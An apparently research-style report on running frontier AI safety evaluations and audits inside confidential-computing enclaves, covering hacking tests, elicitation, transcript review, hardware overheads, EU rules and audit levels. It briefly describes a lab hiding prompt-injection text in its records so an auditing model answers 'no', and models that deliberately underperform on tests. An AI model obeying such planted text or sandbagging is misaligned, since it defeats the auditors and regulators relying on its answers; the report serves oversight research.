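Hacking tests also need a target. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find text hidden in a target computer system. Harder versions can link several machines into a simulated network. The evaluator can host these targets itself, so they add no new difficulty as long as replies are allowed to leave the enclave.

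If the developer allowed only a score to leave the enclave, the targets would have to move inside it, and none of the demonstrations shows how to do that safely. OpenMined's method relies on approving code before it runs, but an agent writes new code during the test. The agent would run that code, and practise hacking, on the machine that holds its own weights. Putting the targets in a separate enclave, joined to the model's enclave by a link that carries only text, would reduce the danger.

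Fixing faults inside an enclave would still be awkward. In the joint exercise, the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. An evaluator would normally log in and fix the fault, but a well-built enclave disables remote login, and changing the measured software produces a new measurement that both sides have to check.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to find the most a model can do. Evaluators vary the prompts, the scaffold and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. In the hacking tests, one model got worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. UK AISI therefore suggests trying settings on a few tasks before each full test.

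Evaluators could try a range of settings in an enclave today, but only if the parties approve the range in advance. PySyft's standard policy allowed approved code to run once. At the 2024 pilot's pace of 28 minutes per run, trying 20 settings one at a time would take more than nine hours of joint calls.

None of the demonstrations fine-tuned a model in an enclave. UK AISI fine-tunes models on material from the field it is testing, because someone determined to misuse a model might do the same. Fine-tuning is harder to accommodate because it usually takes more memory than answering questions and the training program needs access to gradients. Gradients could help an evaluator reverse engineer the model, as Charnock and colleagues also warn. An enclave could run the training and release only the fine-tuned model's answers, but the developer would have to supply the training program or inspect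 the evaluator's.

Evaluators also try to bypass a model's safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a skill. A developer can make this unnecessary by providing a version without filters or refusal training. An enclave can run that version as easily as any other, but its weights would be more dangerous if stolen, so the known physical attacks on enclaves matter more.

Double-blind secrecy also creates a risk of misuse, because a developer that can't read the prompts won't notice if someone has taken over the evaluator's account and is asking for real weapons instructions. A cap on queries would help a little. A second model inside the enclave could also block requests outside the agreed subject, though the evaluator would then have to trust that model with its prompts.

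### Reading the transcripts

Automated scoring leaves a lot for people to check. In the joint exercise, two models judged whether the agents behaved safely. One disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages the judges were too lenient. Newer models may do better, but human readers can also discover that an agent failed because its machine was broken or because it gave up early, which a score would not show.

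The Gemini arrangement allows this kind of reading because the evaluator receives the replies, but Attestable Audits does not, since it gives only a single aggregate result. Developers may be more reluctant to release the model's written reasoning, which the institutes found useful for spotting unsafe behaviour even when the outcome was harmless. McCann-Sayles and Verma list it among the things AI companies heavily restrict.

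*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) offers a possible compromise. It describes a prototype on Intel TDX and one H100 in which one model works on private text inside the enclave and a second model, from a different company, monitors and paraphrases its output. A developer that would refuse to release the original reasoning might release a paraphrase. However, a paraphrase can lose the strange wording that would have made a human reader suspicious, and the prototype's second model has only 8 billion parameters.

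### Models spread over many machines

In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* described GPU enclaves as unable to support work across several GPUs. NVIDIA now offers enclave protection across up to eight Blackwell GPUs.

A machine with eight GPUs can hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. When Vultr loaded the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 onto eight Blackwell GPUs at about one byte per parameter, the model took 89 gibibytes on each GPU and left 64 for requests in progress. That is about 1.3 trillion bytes across the eight GPUs, so a model with 1.3 trillion parameters at one byte each would leave no memory for requests. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters because the models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

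Companies also use extra machines for speed. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a version of GLM-5.2, compressed to 4 bits, running on 24 GPUs in three servers. Four groups of GPUs process prompts and a fifth generates the replies, with a target average of 20 milliseconds or less per token. In this kind of system, the groups that process prompts have to pass on the KV cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for text it has already processed.

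*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI services, cites research showing that an attacker can reconstruct prompts from an unencrypted KV cache. The links between servers therefore need encryption to protect the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's model.

Suitable hardware is arriving. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors that works as one system, encrypts every connection among them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform has entered production and that NVIDIA also offers network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. These are the manufacturer's claims, and none of the demonstrations used the hardware. Attestation is also more complicated with this many components. An NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference,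 covered the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. *CloakLM* cites an attack that rebuilt a model exactly by watching unencrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU. Encryption should stop that attack, but an observer could still learn something from the pattern of messages. When several GPUs share the work of each layer, they typically exchange messages of a regular size at every layer. Counting the messages per token could reveal roughly how many layers the model has, and their size could suggest its width. In a model with experts spread over several machines, message destinations also depend on the words in the prompt.

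The host is best placed to watch this traffic. If the host is the developer, it already knows the architecture, so the risk is that it learns the prompts. It could run guessed prompts through its own copy of the model and look for a matching traffic pattern. This would take a lot of work and might confirm only prompts that the developer already suspected. Sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals would hide the pattern but waste capacity. None of the demonstrations measured such a leak or tried to prevent one.

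### Overheads with different baselines

The published overheads are hard to compare because they answer different questions.

| Case | Figure | Baseline | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot | Under 5% | None of its own | Cited from a separate H100 benchmark |
| TRUCE | 1.1–18% more time per sample | An ordinary run with confidential mode off | Measured |
| Attestable Audits | 10% slower | The same compressed model on four ordinary processor cores | Measured |
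| Attestable Audits | About 110 times slower | The 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU | Measured |
| PAL\*M | About 1–13% more time | The same enclave without the signing system | Measured |
| Pour Demain | 33.4% more time | GLM-5.1 with the same instrumentation, confidential mode off | Measured |
| Gemini test | Under 5% | None of its own | Cited from a 2023 NVIDIA post |
| NVIDIA's own benchmark | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput | The same Blackwell machine with confidential mode off | Measured by the manufacturer |

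For large models, NVIDIA's benchmark is better evidence than the figures the two OpenMined projects cited, since it used a 397-billion-parameter model and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The average performance loss across its fourteen settings was about 4%, though NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. With shorter prompts, the loss grew from 2% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128. EnclaveX found the opposite trend, so batch size alone doesn't predict the loss.

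For question-and-answer tests or agent tasks on a well-tuned machine, a loss of less than 10% seems a reasonable guess. The loss might be a third or more for tests that record activations, until the tools improve. None of these cases measured models spread over several servers, so neither estimate covers them.

### From the tested weights to the model in use

The hash of a weights file identifies the model in the enclave, but the public uses a larger system. A chatbot may add a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), filters on questions and answers, and tools such as web search. The company may update any of these after the test. UK AISI names new tools, further fine-tuning and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as reasons to test again.

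Comparing weight hashes can mislead in both directions. Compressing a model, as DaoCloud did, changes the hash of its weights even if the model behaves almost identically. Removing a filter leaves the hash unchanged but could make the service much more dangerous.

To show that the public service runs the same system that was tested, the developer would need to commit to a list of everything that affects a reply, including the weights, any compression, the serving software, the system prompt, the filters and the tools. The enclave would sign this list along with the test result. The public service would also have to run in enclaves, with attestation reports that cover the same items. An auditor or a user's software could then compare the two lists, and a public log would show each update.

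Some of these pieces exist. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images for its private AI service in a public log, although outsiders can't fully rebuild them from source. Google and Anthropic publish neither source code nor binaries for their designs. OpenPcc's design adds reproducible builds, and the paper reports a prototype tested with an 8-billion-parameter model on Intel TDX and an H100. The design is meant to protect users' prompts, but the same log could hold the list from a safety test.

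The comparison is harder if the public service runs on different chips from the test, as may be the case with Flash-Lite. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline a design that connects an enclave on the main processor to an AI accelerator that lacks built-in enclave support. This might let an attested service use more kinds of chip, though data on the accelerator would presumably be less protected. Somebody would also have to test whether rounding differences between chips affect safety.

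A cheaper check is available now. The evaluator can hold back some of its secret prompts and send them to the public service after release. Suppose the model gives harmful replies to a share p₁ of n prompts in the enclave and to a share p₂ of n similar prompts in public. The standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If the rates are 2% and 5%, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors with 200 prompts in each group, which could easily be chance. With 500 in each group, it is about 2.6, which would be much harder to attribute to chance. This check covers the filters and the system prompt as well as the weights. But it exposes the held-back prompts to the developer, and the result holds only until the next update.

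None of the demonstrations supplied either kind of evidence. Attestable Audits came closest: it proposed a hash check in the user's enclave but did not test it.

The gap is wider for models that a company uses internally before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge those systems' safeguards. Testing a sealed copy in an enclave doesn't solve this, because the company's staff may be running the same weights with more tools, wider permissions and fewer filters.

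## What an audit regime would need besides a working enclave

Suppose engineers solved the remaining problems, so that any frontier model could run in an enclave on an evaluator's secret prompts. A developer could still decline to take part, approve only easy tests or keep a bad result confidential. A workable audit regime would need at least six things that hardware can't supply:

- a duty or incentive for developers to submit their models
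- a right for the auditor to choose the tests
- auditors whom outsiders have reason to think competent and independent
- agreed standards for what counts as evidence
- a way to settle disputes
- repetition, because models and products change after a test.

By December 2026 the European Union had legal powers covering much of the first two requirements, and dispute rules for cases that could end in a fine. Work on auditors' qualifications and standards of evidence was at an early stage. None of the enclave demonstrations had become a routine test.

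### Who can make a developer take part

Until August 2026, even the EU relied on AI companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

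The EU's AI Act now gives the Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do the work, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's summary in *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

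These rules allow deeper access to a model than any of the enclave demonstrations did. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, the ability to change the system's state while using it, and everything the company's employees can access. It sets the deadline and can set a minimum speed. The company must not impose technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can have it switch off any logging that would record the tests.

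The articles on access do not mention enclaves, but they affect how anyone could use one. The logging rule is meant to achieve by order what an enclave achieves by encryption. A regulator can't easily tell whether a company obeyed the order, but an attested enclave would let it check. Under the rule on constraints, a developer that let an enclave release only a score would probably be breaking the law if the evaluators needed to read transcripts.

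Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models, which is weaker than requiring developers to submit every new one. The first enforcement step was a round of information requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, and that the Commission can conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

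The UK's experience shows how fragile a voluntary testing arrangement can be. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. An enclave can address a developer's fear that testers will leak its weights, but it is little help when a government wants to test the models before other countries do.

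In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

A right to choose the tests is hard to reconcile with OpenMined's double-blind procedure, which lets the model owner veto any test. The veto is reasonable between volunteers, but a company under audit could use it to refuse a test it expected to fail. A regulator could let the owner object to code that would leak its secrets, but not to the subject of the questions. Someone other than the owner would then have to decide whether an objection was genuine.

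### AVERI's four levels of assurance

In January 2026, AVERI, which later tested Gemini, set out a plan for an audit regime in *Frontier AI Auditing*, written with contributors from more than twenty other organisations. The paper defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify.

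| Level | Length | Access to models | Rough cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, to several versions, with reasoning text and word probabilities | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with the option to remove safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
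| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records across the company's computers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures come with a warning of "very high uncertainty", and the last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

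The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and can report, for instance, that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one in service, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 the auditor should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that would take every chance to cheat, and its methods include hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips.

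The published Gemini test falls short of AAL-1. AVERI sent prompts to one model and read the replies, whereas an AAL-1 audit also covers several versions of the model, how it behaves with its safety filters off, and interviews about how the company makes decisions. Pour Demain recorded activations, which is closer to the model access at AAL-2, but the rest of an AAL-2 audit takes place in offices and document stores.

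AVERI's plan calls for a secure environment whenever an audit involves sensitive assets, and wants that environment to also stop the company from watching the tests. AVERI lists "confidential evaluations at scale" among the research needed for the two highest levels, and says that techniques like OpenMined's 2024 pilot need "significant efficiency improvements" before they are viable for frontier models.

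That judgement is unclear about which kind of efficiency is lacking. If it means computing time, later measurements weaken it, since the enclave's own overhead on a large, well-tuned model is often below 10%. It is better supported for staff time, because approval took up nearly all of the 2024 pilot, and for model size. The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted a workshop in May, and its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that confidential computing was typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

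A harder problem for enclaves is what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer may have dozens of models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may also protect its public interface well but store its weights insecurely, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved. An enclave test is especially prone to this error because it is built to examine one model and shut out everything else.

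### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation takes the opposite approach. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop defines it as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. AVERI's plan cites the precedent of US regulators, who place people inside the largest financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

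| | Embedded evaluator | Enclave test |
|---|---|---|
| Can find | Unannounced models, past incidents, disabled filters, broken internal rules | How one identified model responds to an agreed test |
| Likely to miss | What staff hide, and what the evaluator has no time to read | Everything outside the enclave |
| Company secrets exposed | Research plans, security details, private conversations | Whatever the egress rules release |
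| Evaluator's secrets exposed | Its questions, and often its test prompts | The prompts, if the enclave or its code fails |
| Evidence for outsiders | The evaluator's word and any documents it may publish | A signed record, if the parties publish it |

An embedded evaluator can notice something that nobody thought to ask about, which no enclave can do. But evaluators remember what they have seen, so a company must rely on confidentiality agreements, whereas an enclave would delete the data. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share the staff's outlook. The Commission's call mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possible safeguards.

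Enclave tests and embedded evaluators would work well together. Most enclave tests lack evidence that the tested weights are the ones in service, and an embedded evaluator with access to the live systems could check this by comparing hashes. The evaluator could also use the enclave to run private prompts without passing them through the company's ordinary logs.

Several questions on the workshop's agenda are still undecided, and an enclave would not resolve them. The Commission asks how long an evaluator should stay, who settles a disagreement about widening the investigation, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report.

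### An auditor in a box

Auditor-in-a-box, a prototype released in 2026, is meant to automate some of an embedded evaluator's work. It runs an open language model inside an enclave on Tinfoil's platform, and the model answers agreed questions about one party's private records. For example, an auditor might ask whether a lab had trained on certain personal data and learn only "yes" or "no".

The two sides first negotiate a plan, which sets out the inputs, each step of the computation and what the box may release. Steps can be ordinary Python code or instructions to the model. Both sides sign the plan before they send in any data. In one worked example, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's chats for misuse without being free to read them:

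1. The model checks the company's monitoring question against a published policy. If the question strays outside the policy, nothing else runs.
2. The model applies the approved question to the chats.
3. Ordinary code searches the result for personal details and withholds results that concern too few people.
4. The model checks the result against the policy once more, and the company receives it only if it passes.

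Negotiating a plan is harder than reviewing normal code because a small change in an instruction's wording can change a language model's answers, and neither side can see how the model will behave on the other's data. The developers compare the task to drafting a contract and say it needs better tools.

Limiting the output is the scheme's strongest protection, because simple code can enforce it whatever the model does. If the box releases one bit per run, a run can't leak a document. As with exported activations, though, the limit has to cover the whole series of runs. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so an auditor free to choose a new question each week could identify one value among about a million in 20 weeks:

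2^20 = 1,048,576

That would be enough to find out roughly how many GPUs a lab had used for a secret training run.

The model will sometimes accuse a lab wrongly. The prototype's developers argue that whenever an accusation is false, some further fact must exist that would show it, so the accused lab has a set time to appeal by submitting more context or proposing a follow-up question. The enclave evaluates the appeal privately. A public log records each attempt, so a lab can't secretly keep rewording its evidence until something works. The developers are too optimistic about records, because a lab accused of using a dataset would need complete logs to show that it hadn't, and those may not exist. Appeals also correct only false accusations, since nobody appeals when the model wrongly clears a lab.

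A dishonest lab could try to cause that second error with prompt injection, hiding text in its records that instructs the model to answer "no". Because the model is open, the lab can practise on its own copy until the trick works. A private model would make this practice harder, but the lab would then have to worry that the model's answers might contain hidden information.

Even if the model never made a mistake, the box could examine only the records it received. A signed result proves that a certain question about certain data got a certain answer. The lab might have left files out or done the forbidden training on another cluster. The developers propose that a human auditor with wide access set up the questions, connect the box to the lab's working systems, and return periodically to check that it is still connected. The box would therefore reduce an embedded evaluator's work between visits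 but could not replace the evaluator. The prototype has run example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, and its developers describe it as basic.

### Searching the training data

Inspecting training data can reveal risks that testing a model's answers would miss, because a model that underperforms on purpose can't change what it was trained on. EleutherAI and OpenMined tried this with the non-public dataset mentioned earlier. They used PySyft's ordinary single-owner procedure, without an enclave, and the outside evaluator received only a summary of the results.

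The evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, and the UK institute supplied a set rich in material about the agents. The search used a standard method called TF-IDF, which favours documents that use a term often when few other documents use it. In its common form, the score is

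(occurrences in the document) × log(all documents ÷ documents containing the term)

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant documents that the search returned (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search missed about two-fifths of the relevant documents on the two viruses. This matters because, as EleutherAI notes, a large model can learn effectively from only a few loosely related documents. Such a search can therefore provide useful evidence that relevant documents are present, but little evidence that they are absent. The evaluator could calculate the miss rate only because the team already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real company's data would not know that.

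EleutherAI also noted that the project had not solved the problem of assuring the evaluator that the search ran as specified and on the promised data. An enclave could verify that the search ran as specified, but someone would still have to show that the dataset in the enclave was the one used in training, perhaps with a signed training record of the kind AICert produced.

### Qualified auditors and standards of evidence

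The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations in July 2026, and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that they responded positively but raised concerns. The office says its views may change. Binding rules already exist for experts whom the Commission appoints itself. The Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months and assess their information security.

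AVERI's plan goes further, calling for an accreditation programme and a non-profit body, modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, that would inspect auditors and could revoke their credentials. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. AVERI would probably benefit from such a system, since it exists to promote audits, but financial auditing has shown why auditors need supervision too.

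Shared standards of evidence are at a similarly early stage. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU that includes the UK, the United States and Singapore. AISI (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance, written to support outside evaluators. On the technical side, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) gave secure evaluation infrastructure its own section in an international list of research priorities.

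The US government has a more direct link to the enclave projects. In March 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential (CAISI, 2026). The findings will inform voluntary standards. CAISI's examples are measurements of AI's effect on workers and productivity, so the agreement is not a commitment to test frontier models for dangerous skills in enclaves.

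### Disputes about a test that one side cannot see

Secrecy makes disputes harder to settle. If an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous answers, the developer will want to see the prompts, but showing them would spoil them for later tests. AVERI's plan would let companies correct factual errors before publication and send unresolved disagreements to arbitration. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

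The EU's rules for cases that could end in a fine might allow outside experts to review an audit's prompts while keeping them secret from the company being audited. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the Commission's file without redactions, provided they don't share the contents with the company. An expert could then check whether the prompts were fair and the grading sound without the company's staff learning the prompts. This may not work in practice, because the Commission could class the prompts as its own internal documents, which the right of access does not cover.

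### Keeping a result up to date

A finding about a model can go out of date within days. AVERI's plan calls for more frequent checks on things that change faster, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of a company's governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the live service. Each finding would come with a list of the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions changed.

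Enclave tests suit this pattern because much of the work of approving code and checking software doesn't need repeating unless one of them changes. Each new run would still need unused prompts, and the monitoring would need to detect changes to the model in service. Attestable Audits proposed a public registry and a check in the user's enclave for this purpose. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights. An auditor could then use the signatures to check whether current answers came from the weights it had tested.
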